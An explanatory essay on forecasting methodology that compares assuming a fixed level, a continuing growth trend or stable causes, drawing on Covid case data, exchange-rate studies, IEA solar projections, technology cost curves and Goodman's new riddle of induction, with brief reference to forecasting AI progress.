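# Fixed levels, continuing trends and stable causes: three status-quo assumptions in AI forecasting

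## Three things a forecaster can hold constant

Forecasters usually pick some feature of the present, assume it will last, and work out what follows. This is commonly called "assuming the status quo". The phrase is clear enough for something that hardly changes, such as the number of bridges in an old town, but ambiguous for something that grows fast. A growing quantity has a present value, a present rate of growth and a set of causes that produce both, and holding one of these fixed often means letting another change. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on which one the forecaster holds fixed, because computing power, spending and measured ability have all grown quickly.

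In *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of lecture notes for a university course, Jacob Steinhardt lists several assumptions a person could have made in February 2020, just before Covid-19 spread across Europe and America. One was that the world at the end of March would look as it did in mid-February. Others were that the number of free intensive-care beds, or the number of Covid cases, would stay about the same. Steinhardt thinks that most people, if asked, would have rejected the assumption about cases, but that most were implicitly relying on the one about the world in general. He cites no survey, though the claim is easy to believe. He argues that a better method was to plot the cases, extend the line through the recent points, and use the projected cases to work out what would happen to the beds and everything else.

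These assumptions contradict each other. If cases multiply and a steady share of patients need intensive care, hospitals run out of free beds and daily life does not go on as usual. Yet the person who expected an ordinary March and the person who expected cases to keep multiplying could both claim to be assuming that the present would continue.

### Level, trend and regime

A forecaster can assume three kinds of persistence. *Level persistence* is the assumption that a quantity keeps its current value. *Trend persistence* is the assumption that it keeps its current growth rate. *Regime persistence* is the assumption that the causal relations producing the quantity stay the same, even if its level or growth rate changes.

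In symbols, let y(t) be the value today and y(t+h) the value h years from now. Let g be the present yearly growth rate, x the causes of y, and f the function that turns those causes into y. Then:

- Level persistence: y(t+h) = y(t)
- Trend persistence: y(t+h) = y(t) × (1 + g)^h
- Regime persistence: y(t+h) = f(x(t+h)), with the same f as today

The three assumptions can give very different forecasts, as an invented example shows. A plant nursery grew 100 seedlings in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third. It spent £50, £100 and £200 in those years, so each pound has always produced two seedlings. The owner has just signed a contract that fixes the budget at £250 a year for the next three years.

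| Year | Level persistence | Trend persistence | Regime persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 800 | 500 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 6 | 400 | 3,200 | 500 |

By the sixth year the highest forecast is eight times the lowest, and all of them start from the same records.

The regime persistence forecast falls between the other two in this example, but it doesn't have to. If the owner had signed for £600 a year, the same two seedlings per pound would give 1,200 in year four, well above the trend. A budget frozen at £200 would give the same result as the level forecast, and a budget that kept doubling would give the same result as the trend forecast. Regime persistence therefore needs a forecast of the causes before it can produce a number, and that forecast needs its own assumption. A person who expects the budget to keep doubling because it has doubled so far is applying trend persistence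 to the budget instead of the number of seedlings.

The relation between cause and effect can also change. If the nursery buys a better greenhouse and gets three seedlings from each pound, the regime forecast of 500 will be wrong even though the budget forecast was right.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt takes his terms from mathematics. A zeroth-order approximation of a curve near a point keeps only the curve's height there, and a first-order approximation also keeps its slope. Similarly, a zeroth-order forecast treats the world as roughly constant, while a first-order forecast extends a line through recent data. These correspond, though not exactly, to level persistence and trend persistence.

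A trend line can be fitted to the numbers themselves or to their logarithms. A straight line through the numbers adds the same amount in every period, while a straight line through the logarithms multiplies by the same factor, which is what trend persistence means here. The difference was large for British Covid data. Confirmed cases were stable until February 23, 2020 and then rose. A straight line fitted to the figures from February 15 to 25 predicts about 0.002 extra cases per million people each day. The logarithmic line fitted poorly from late January to late February, then much better from the end of February to the middle of March, when it also predicted far more cases.

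The forecaster also has to choose which variable to extrapolate. As Steinhardt points out, someone who extrapolated the number of free intensive-care beds in late February, using the same method on the same date, would have expected little change, because the beds hadn't started to fill.

Steinhardt complicates the zeroth-order category by including averages of similar past cases. His example is a student who adds up the problems in a homework assignment and expects to need seven hours, although the last three assignments each took between 12 and 16. The average of those earlier assignments is the better forecast. Forecasters call such a set of comparable cases a *reference class*. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in cases of that kind. If 3 of the last 20 assignments came in late, the base rate of lateness is 15%. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an article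 on the forecasting website Metaculus, notes that people often use "base rate" and "reference class" interchangeably, which hides the choice of which cases to compare.

The average and the latest value are about the same for homework, but they differ for a growing quantity. The nursery's average over three years is about 233 seedlings, so a forecaster who used those years as the reference class would predict a sharp fall from 400. A forecaster who instead averaged the fourth-year growth rates of other young nurseries and applied the result to this one would also be using a reference class, but would predict growth. Whether averaging past cases assumes a constant level depends on whether the forecaster averages values or growth rates.

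The distinction between a fixed level and a continuing trend is easy to blur. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, an AI-safety textbook chapter that uses Steinhardt's terms, describes zeroth-order forecasting as averaging three to five similar examples, but also as assuming that "recent patterns will continue", which could include a steady growth rate.

Zeroth- and first-order forecasts of different things can also conflict. Tesla's revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and Steinhardt calculates that at that pace the company would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. Continued growth at that rate is therefore incompatible with an economy that looks roughly as it does now. He judges that the growth forecast was the right one to follow for Covid, but guesses that the constant economy is closer to the truth for Tesla. He leaves the general rule for choosing as an exercise for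 his students. CeSIA suggests treating each forecast as a probability distribution and mixing them, so that an estimate of 3–4 years between major breakthroughs and another of 1.5–2 years might combine into 2–3 years with a wider margin of error. Mixing is sensible when a forecaster is unsure which assumption holds, but it still requires deciding how much weight to give each one, which was the original point of disagreement.

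### Why the past does not choose between them

The principle that the future will resemble the past doesn't help a forecaster choose among the three assumptions, because all three satisfy it. Level persistence holds y constant, trend persistence holds g constant, and regime persistence holds f constant.

Philosophers know a general form of this problem. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no observation logically guarantees a prediction, and that people predict from habits formed by past regularities. Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s, thought this answer reasonable but incomplete, because only some regularities lead people to expect more of the same and Hume gave no way to tell which ones.

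Goodman made the point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. If every emerald examined before t was green, then every one of them was also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, at least if support is only a matter of counting instances that fit. But an emerald not examined before t would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

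Goodman argues that whether a word needs a date in its definition depends on the language one starts from. This is his reply to the obvious objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a date. He uses a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman concludes that you can find regularities anywhere.

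Goodman's riddle isn't limited to gemstones. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, stresses that Goodman meant it to cover the projection of any characteristic from one set of cases to another, including from the past to the future. The nursery's three figures, for example, fit at least three rules. If the number of seedlings doubles every year, there will be 800 in year four. If the yearly increase itself rises by 100, there will be 700. If the number doubles until year three and then stays level, there will be 400. The last rule looks contrived, but anyone who applies level persistence to this series is committed to it. It might be true, since budgets do stop growing, but the three figures alone can't show whether it is.

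Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, he prefers the one whose terms are better established in past predictions. People have used "green" in many such predictions and "grue" in almost none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman*, a hypothesis is projectible if some instances support it, none contradict it, some cases remain unexamined, and better-entrenched rivals have overridden every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If two conflicting hypotheses both meet the first three conditions and neither overrides the other, Goodman classes both as "nonprojectible".

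February 2020 comes close to that last case. "Daily life goes on as it has" had decades of support. "Cases rise by a steady percentage" had only a few weeks of support, but epidemiologists have long projected growth rates, and they do so in ordinary vocabulary. Entrenchment rules out grue, but it doesn't determine whether to project a familiar level or a familiar growth rate when the two conflict.

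A rival reply does no better on this point. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a family of views on which reasonable projection depends on what would have been the case without the observation. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, and on these views that is why projecting "green" is reasonable. The test works for emeralds, but both regularities from February 2020 pass it, because cases would have been multiplying and offices and schools would have been open whether or not anyone had counted the cases.

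Knowing how one depended on the other could separate them. Infections fill hospitals, and full hospitals close schools, so someone who understood this chain could see that rising cases would disrupt daily life well before changes in daily life slowed the cases. This is an argument from regime persistence, and it too has a limit. When people stayed at home, they slowed the spread of the virus, and the early doubling time did not last.

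### Base rates, tournaments and superforecasters

The choice of reference class raises the same difficulty for probabilities. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes how the probability of an event can change with how it is classified, and argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define it by frequencies. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, another chapter of Steinhardt's notes, gives the example of an article about the 2016 US election that placed Donald Trump in the class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". The article found that no such candidate had ever won, then raised the resulting 0% to 3% because of his polling. The chapter recommends looking for the simplest class available, which limits a forecaster's freedom in choosing a class but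 doesn't remove it.

If we can't settle by argument which feature to project, we might settle it with a record of results. A *forecasting tournament* is a competition that scores people, teams or algorithms on the accuracy of their probability estimates. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known one, started in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

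The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters* and put them together in elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that the group did not slide back towards the average from one year to the next, although some of the experts the project consulted had expected it to. This is good evidence of skill rather than luck, at least on the kind of question that IARPA asked.

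Those questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Over such periods, it often matters little whether a forecaster assumes a fixed level or a continuing trend. For a quantity that doubles every year, the two forecasts differ by about 6% after one month and by a factor of two after twelve. After ten years they differ by a factor of about 1,000. Superforecasters have since made forecasts about AI over similarly long periods, most prominently in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022.

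## Assuming the present level stays fixed

As a forecasting rule, level persistence gives the *no-change forecast*, y(t+h) = y(t). It needs only the current value and no theory of how the series changes. *Some simple forecasting methods*, part of a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, calls it the naive method and uses it as a benchmark that more elaborate methods ought to beat, though for some series almost none do.

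### Random walks

A *random walk* is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. If the steps average zero, and earlier steps give no clue to later ones, the walk has no drift. Writing e for the step:

y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t+1)

After h periods the series has taken h steps, so:

y(t+h) = y(t) + e(t+1) + e(t+2) + … + e(t+h)

In a random walk without drift, each future step has an expected value of zero, so the expected value of the series at any future time is its present value, y(t). The expected value is also the forecast with the smallest average squared error, so nobody who knows only the past of the series can do better than the no-change forecast.

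The forecaster can also work out how large the errors will typically be. If each step has a standard deviation of σ and the steps are uncorrelated, their variances add up to hσ² after h periods, so the typical error is σ√h. *Prediction intervals*, from the same textbook, gives this formula for naive forecasts. Suppose a price moves up or down by £1 each day on the toss of a coin. The no-change forecast typically misses by £1 after one day, £2 after four days and £10 after a hundred. It is still the best available forecast after a hundred days.

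### Exchange rates

Economists have found the rule unusually hard to beat for exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested it against three leading economic models of the time, using the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound, and its average rate against a group of trading partners. The models explained these rates by some mix of differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also included trade balances.

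Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to monthly data starting in March 1973, when the major currencies began to float. From November 1976 they made forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added another month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, using data up to June 1981. Where an economic model needed future interest rates or money supply, they put in the actual later figures, which no working forecaster has.

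The experiment is a fairly pure test of regime persistence because the economic models used the actual values of their causal variables rather than forecasts of them. In the main comparison, none of the models had a lower error than the no-change forecast at any horizon. In a variant that replaced the money figures with price levels, the three models' errors for the mark's exchange rate at twelve months ranged from 15.25% to 17.52%, compared with 12.98% for the no-change forecast.

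The no-change forecasts themselves had large errors. The table shows the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, in approximate percentages. The last column multiplies the one-month error by √12, which gives the twelve-month error expected under a random walk without drift.

| Dollar against | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month × √12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 3.17 | 8.71 | 12.98 | 11.0 |
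| Yen | 3.70 | 11.58 | 18.31 | 12.8 |
| Pound | 2.56 | 6.45 | 9.96 | 8.9 |
| Trade-weighted average | 1.99 | 6.09 | 8.65 | 6.9 |

All four errors grew somewhat faster than the square root of the horizon. A slow drift could cause this, and so could a tendency for each step to go in the same direction as the last. But the forecasts cover less than five years, which is only four separate twelve-month periods, so the faster growth is weak evidence of either. Meese and Rogoff concluded that the random walk was as good a predictor as any they tried, and that "it does not predict well".

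Letting the rate drift at its average past pace, a form of trend persistence, didn't help much. It improved the pound forecasts by about 0.5% at six and twelve months but did much worse for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. Meese and Rogoff doubted that exchange rates follow a random walk exactly, but they argued that a slightly wrong rule can still forecast better than a richer model. The richer model has to estimate its parameters from limited data, which introduces errors, while the no-change forecast has no parameters to estimate.

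Later researchers have found limited exceptions. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, surveyed the field and reran many of the tests. She found that some predictors work for some countries over short periods, that none works across all countries and periods, and that the random walk without drift is the hardest benchmark to beat. She notes that US Federal Reserve staff typically hold the dollar constant in their baseline forecasts.

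*Exchange rate predictability* (Jackson and Magkonis, 2024) collected 8,413 published forecast errors and divided each by the error of a random walk, which forecasts no change. The average ratio was 1.042, so the models did about 4% worse on average. They did better at longer horizons and when they were built on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move to even out prices between countries. Studies in top journals reported better forecasts, which Jackson and Magkonis treat as evidence of publication bias. If unsuccessful models are less likely to be published, the true average ratio is higher than 1.042.

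Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, report that a standard model fitted the dollar poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s but has fitted it increasingly well since, which they credit to central banks that target inflation. They measure how well the model fits existing data, and Rossi warns that a good fit of this kind doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Still, if Engel and Wu are right, the economic relations themselves changed, and forecasters would have had less reason to assume stable causes in 1980 than they do now.

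It is also unclear whether machine learning can beat the random walk. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) forecast the US-Canadian dollar exchange rate over 18 months. Of five methods, only linear regression beat the random walk on their significance test. But they used monthly averages, and Meese and Rogoff had warned that averaging a random walk makes its steps look correlated, which gives a regression a pattern to exploit. The random walk also had a smaller average percentage error than any of the five methods.

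### Yes/no questions

Many forecasting questions ask whether an event will happen. For these questions, level persistence can mean that the state stays fixed, so an event that hasn't happened won't happen. It can also mean that the *hazard* stays fixed, which is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before.

If the hazard is p, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through h years is (1 − p)^h. The chance that the event happens at some point in those h years is therefore:

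1 − (1 − p)^h

Suppose a sea wall has a 0.1% chance of failing in any year. Someone who assumes the wall's present state stays fixed gives a 0% chance of failure over any period. Someone who assumes the hazard stays fixed gives 0.1% for next year and about 7.5% for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, since 1 − 0.999^78 is about 0.075. The gap between the two forecasts is much larger at higher hazards.

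| Yearly hazard | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 78 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 54% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 98% |

A long record without failures does not show that the hazard is zero. A wall with a yearly hazard of 0.1% has a 92% chance of standing for 78 years, and one with a hazard of 1% still has a 46% chance. So 78 years without a failure makes a 5% hazard very unlikely but provides little evidence about whether the hazard is 0.1% or zero.

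Accuracy scores barely differ between the two assumptions when the event is rare. If the true chance is 7.5%, a forecaster who answers 0% will have a Brier score that is, on average, only about 0.006 worse than that of one who answers 7.5%. Over a single year, with a true chance of 0.1%, the difference is one millionth. A good record on short-term questions therefore can't show which assumption a forecaster relies on, or whether that assumption would work over a century.

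The formula can also convert a long-range probability, such as a forecast of extinction by 2100, into the constant hazard it implies. A 10% chance over 78 years, for example, implies a hazard of about 0.135% a year. But a constant hazard is also an assumption. Sea walls age, and if the 0.1% hazard were multiplied by 1.03 every year, the chance of failure over 78 years would be about 26%.

### Solar power and the choice of quantity

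Even for ordinary quantities, a forecaster who assumes that "the level stays the same" has to say which level. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, gives the example of American petrol prices, which rose for decades after 1946. Apart from a jump between 1979 and 1981, most of the rise was due to general inflation. A forecaster who assumed a fixed dollar price would have missed the rise, but one who assumed a fixed inflation-adjusted price and had a reasonable forecast of inflation would have predicted most of it.

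The same ambiguity appears in a long-running argument about solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios for each energy source. A well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra compares its past projections with the solar capacity actually installed each year. According to Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the main scenario kept annual installations at about their current level. Installations then grew, and the next edition projected a flat line again from the new, higher figure.

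This was level persistence applied to yearly additions rather than to total capacity. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that the world has 500 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity after adding 100 GW in the past year, and that no panels wear out.

| What stays fixed | Additions in year 10 | Total capacity after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 0 GW | 500 GW |
| Yearly additions | 100 GW | 1,500 GW |
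| Growth of additions, at 25% a year | 931 GW | 4,657 GW |

By holding yearly additions fixed, the IEA was projecting that solar capacity would triple in ten years. Critics sometimes mistake this for a projection of no growth. *Solar Growth Actual Versus Weo* charts yearly additions and describes the IEA as expecting capacity to level off, but a flat line on that chart means capacity rises by the same amount every year. The projections were still far too low, because yearly additions were growing fast.

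pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario in the 2018 edition had yearly additions declining to 90 GW by 2035. By early 2022 at the latest, the industry had installed about 135 GW in a year, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the 2025 edition has additions averaging 540 to 650 GW a year through 2035, depending on the scenario. Even the lower figure is six times the earlier 90 GW, though it is an average over many years rather than a forecast for a single year.

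The IEA defends its scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. Each shows what would follow from a given set of policies, and the main one in 2018 assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them as they expired. The agency does use the word "forecast" for other work, such as the outlook to 2030 in *Renewable electricity*. The distinction is fair, because an outcome above a scenario's projection doesn't prove the scenario wrong if governments adopted stronger policies than it assumed.

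But the defence doesn't explain why the line was flat. Koomey points out that if policy had driven the earlier growth, keeping the same policy should have kept the growth going. He adds that the cost of a panel has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. In the invented example, twenty years of constant additions would multiply total capacity by five and cut costs by 40% to 49%. It would be strange if cheaper panels attracted no extra buyers, so steady causes did not imply steady additions.

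Weak policy assumptions do not explain the whole error. According to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), a journal study of the Outlook's editions from 1993 to 2022 found that even the most ambitious scenarios had badly underestimated solar power, though the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Commercial analysts, who did call their numbers forecasts, made a similar mistake. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, PV Tech notes, and the industry passed that level well before 2024.

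### When the assumption fails

*Steady drift* is the most obvious problem with a no-change forecast. Suppose a series rises by 1 a month on average, with random monthly steps of about 4. After one month, the forecast is too low by 1 on average, which is small compared with the noise. After 36 months, it is too low by 36 on average, while the noise has grown only to about 24, because drift grows in proportion to time and noise grows with the square root of time.

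*Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) tested forecasts of Bitcoin's price from 11 yearly starting points between 2014 and 2024. The no-change forecast did best one to three months ahead, but a simple rising curve beat it at 12 to 24 months. Bitcoin is about as favourable a case for a trend forecast as anyone could choose, because its price rose from cents to tens of thousands of dollars. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often trend forecasts beat no-change forecasts in general.

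Assuming a fixed level can be wrong even when nothing speeds up, because some quantities *accumulate*. Total solar capacity rises as long as new panels outnumber those that wear out, and the chance that the sea wall has failed rises every year even though its hazard stays the same. Holding such a total fixed amounts to forecasting that the additions will stop.

Long horizons make both problems worse, and a series that looks stable over two years may not be stable over ten. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* asks readers to guess how many people the United States deported in 2018, given the figures up to 2016. Despite a change of president, the 2016 figure of 332,227 was within 2% of the answer, 337,287. It was also closer than the average of the previous five years, about 382,000. But a forecaster using the same rule in 2001 would have predicted 189,026 deportations for 2013, and the actual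 number was 432,281.

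## Assuming the present growth rate continues

A forecaster who expects growth can add one term to the random walk:

y(t+1) = y(t) + m + e(t+1)

The new term, m, is the *drift*, or average step. The random part, e, still averages zero, and s is its standard deviation. After h periods:

y(t+h) = y(t) + hm + e(t+1) + … + e(t+h)

If the average change per period, m, were known, the forecast for h periods ahead would be y(t) + hm, where y(t) is the latest value. In practice, forecasters have to estimate m, usually by averaging the last T changes. The values in between cancel out, leaving (y(t) − y(t−T))/T, so the forecast extends a straight line through the latest value and the one T periods earlier.

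### Linear and logarithmic scales

That line represents trend persistence only if y is the logarithm of the quantity. On a linear scale, a rising line means percentage growth slows. The plant nursery's output rose by an average of 150 seedlings a year, and adding 150 each year gives 550, 700 and 850 for the next three years. Its growth would drop from 100% a year to 38%, then 27%, then 21%.

On a logarithmic scale, drift and noise represent proportional changes in the quantity. A drift of 0.1 multiplies the quantity by e^0.1, or about 1.105, each year. With noise of 0.3, a typical random step multiplies or divides it by about 1.35.

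Armstrong thinks multiplicative growth usually describes economic behaviour better than additive growth. But it is risky over long periods, so he suggests an additive trend as a more cautious choice for a growing series. For a steeply falling series, the multiplicative trend is the more cautious choice, because a straight line eventually drops below zero. He quotes Mark Twain's calculation that the Lower Mississippi, which had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, would be a mile and three-quarters long in another 742 years. If the river, about 1,000 miles long by Twain's figures, kept losing the same percentage instead, it would still be about 400 miles long by then.

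Forecasters can also extrapolate a change in the growth rate. They may want to do this when a doubling time seems to be getting shorter, as it does for METR's *time horizon*, a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. Such forecasts have a poor record. Armstrong reviewed eight studies that tried an acceleration term, which improved accuracy in one and reduced it in five. He also describes a comparison of six methods on 98 annual sales series, in which the models that squared the time variable were especially inaccurate. But the researchers in the eight studies hadn't chosen series they had reason to expect would accelerate, so their results are weak evidence about a series with a known cause of acceleration.

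### When a trend beats no change

Suppose a series really does follow a random walk with drift. The no-change forecast misses all of the drift, hm, as well as the random steps, whose total variance is hs². Its expected squared error is:

h²m² + hs²

The trend forecast faces the same random steps, but it includes an estimate of the drift. The average of T past steps has a variance of s²/T, and any mistake in it counts h times over, so the expected squared error is:

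hs² + h²s²/T

Both errors contain hs², and h² multiplies the rest of each. The trend forecast therefore has the smaller expected error when m² is greater than s²/T, which for a rising series means:

m > s/√T

For a falling series, the same rule applies to the size of the drift. The rule does not depend on the forecast horizon, so if the trend is the better forecast for next year, it is also the better forecast for 20 years ahead.

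With a drift of 0.1, noise of 0.3 and ten past steps, the threshold is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. The drift is just above it, so extrapolating the trend gives a slightly lower expected squared error than assuming a fixed level. The table shows the expected squared errors for this series and how they change with more or less data.

| Years ahead | No change | Trend, T = 5 | Trend, T = 10 | Trend, T = 30 |
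|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.70 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 5.80 | 9.00 | 5.40 | 3.00 |

With ten years of data, the trend forecast's error is 1% lower than the fixed-level forecast's when predicting one year ahead and about 5% lower when predicting ten years ahead. With five years of data, its error is higher at every horizon. Rearranging the rule gives T > (s/m)², so this series needs more than nine years of data before its trend is worth using.

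A real forecaster doesn't know m and has to estimate it from the same short record. If ten years of data give an estimated drift of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.095, the true drift could easily be zero or 0.2, so the data can't show which side of the threshold it is on.

The amount of data needed varies enormously between real series. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated the drift and noise in the logarithm of yearly costs for 66 technologies. The table applies the rule to four of them.

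| Technology | Yearly drift | Noise | Years of data needed | Years available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | Under 1 | 38 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 34 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 16 | 40 |
| Crude oil | +0.01 | 0.07 | 49 | 23 |

The last two thresholds are approximate because the published drifts are rounded. Still, one year's change is enough to make a trend forecast worthwhile for transistors, while the oil record would need to be about twice as long as it is.

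All of this assumes that the drift stays the same. A change in the relations or parameters that generate a series is called a *structural break*, and it can reverse the result. Suppose the drift was m in the past but averages n over the forecast period. The no-change forecast now has an expected squared error of h²n² + hs², while the trend forecast has one of h²(m − n)² + hs² + h²s²/T. For a series that was rising, the trend wins only if:

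n > m/2 + s²/(2mT)

With plenty of data, the last term is close to zero, and the condition is roughly that future growth must exceed half of past growth. In the example with 30 years of data, n must exceed 0.065. If growth stops, the trend forecast's expected squared error after ten years is 2.2, compared with 0.9 for the no-change forecast.

The possibility of a break also makes it harder to choose T. A longer record averages out more noise, but its older steps may come from a period when the growth rate was different. Armstrong cites a 1990 study of US population forecasts in which accuracy improved as the record lengthened to ten years. Records longer than that improved accuracy only slightly, except in fast-growing states.

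### Damped trends

A forecaster who expects growth to slow, but doesn't know when, can make it fade gradually. In a *damped trend*, each period's growth is a fixed fraction φ (the Greek letter phi) of the previous period's:

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × growth

When φ is 0, the bracket is 0 and the formula gives the no-change forecast. When φ is 1, the bracket is h and the formula gives the full trend. For values between 0 and 1, the bracket rises toward φ/(1 − φ) as h grows, as the table shows.

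| φ | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 16.3 | 49 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | None |

If the logarithm of a quantity is now growing by 0.1 a year, a forecast with φ = 0.9 puts the quantity at about 1.8 times today's value in ten years, compared with 2.7 times if the full trend continues. The forecast with φ = 0.9 never rises above about 2.5 times today's value. Setting φ to 0.9 or 0.98 gives almost the same forecast for next year but very different ones for 20 years ahead, so a good short-term record does little to show which value to use over the long term.

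The best-known evidence for damping comes from forecasting competitions, in which researchers try many methods on the same series. Armstrong describes a 1985 test by Gardner and McKenzie on 1,001 series from the M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982. Their method based the amount of damping on the data and damped erratic trends more heavily. It substantially improved accuracy, especially at long horizons, and made large errors less likely.

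Gardner and McKenzie's method selected damping for 70% of the monthly and quarterly series but only 20% of the annual ones. The forecasts also extended only up to 18 months for monthly series and six years for annual ones. The test is therefore good evidence for damping a noisy monthly trend, but much weaker evidence for damping a steady annual trend over 20 years.

### The costs of 53 technologies

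Farmer and Lafond measured the errors of trend forecasts for real technologies. Most of their cost data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Of the 66 series, they kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in each series, they estimated the drift using only the previous five yearly changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

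Farmer and Lafond forecast with a random walk, which starts from the latest cost rather than from a line fitted through all past costs. With a fitted line, an unusually expensive year is a temporary deviation and the forecast returns to the line, whereas in a random walk it raises every later value. They report that the random walk was more accurate on average, particularly at short horizons.

Transistor costs are much noisier than milk prices, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own recent noise before combining the results. If the model is right, the average squared error should then grow roughly in proportion to h + h²/T, which is the trend formula divided by s². The errors did grow this way, but were about twice as large as the formula predicts for independent steps. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to positive correlation between steps, meaning that a year of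 unusually fast progress tends to follow another. With enough correlation, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon, but they chose the amount to produce this match, and estimates from most of the individual series were lower.

Several results suggest that trends persist. Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 years to 16, as they should if growth rates are stable. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, although beyond that costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted. Structural breaks occurred, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless.

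The choice of technologies makes the trend forecasts look more accurate than they should. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 series, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, after examining the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Of the remaining 53 series, 39 are for chemicals or metals. The chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so few of those forecasts were tested against the oil shocks that began the following year.

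Farmer and Lafond also didn't compare the trend with a no-change forecast, but their estimates suggest that the trend would usually have been more accurate. Technologies that improved faster had noisier costs, and they fitted a line to this relationship. Under the comparison rule, a five-year trend is the better choice for a technology on that line once its costs fall by more than about 1.4% a year, or about 2% after allowing for the correlation. Most of the 53 technologies improved faster than that.

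Predicting costs from production instead of time would have produced similar errors in most cases. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares trend forecasts with forecasts from *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

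Growth in production seems to be less steady than the fall in costs. Farmer and Lafond warned of this but still extrapolated solar energy as an illustration. It had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and at that pace it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, puts solar output in 2024 at 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh), roughly 2% of the useful energy the world consumes. At his estimate of current growth, about 30% a year, the share would be only about 5% in 2027. The two calculations measure total energy differently, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Solar power therefore grew much faster than the IEA's flat projections but still fell well short of its past trend.

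### Saturation

A quantity with a limit can't grow at a constant rate forever. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* uses *saturation* to mean that fast growth eventually meets forces that slow it down. In early 2020, for example, Covid cases were doubling about every 4.5 days. If that had continued from a few hundred cases, everyone in the world would have been infected within four months.

The simplest model of saturation is the *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve whose growth rate falls as the quantity, y, approaches its ceiling, L:

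growth rate = k(1 − y/L)

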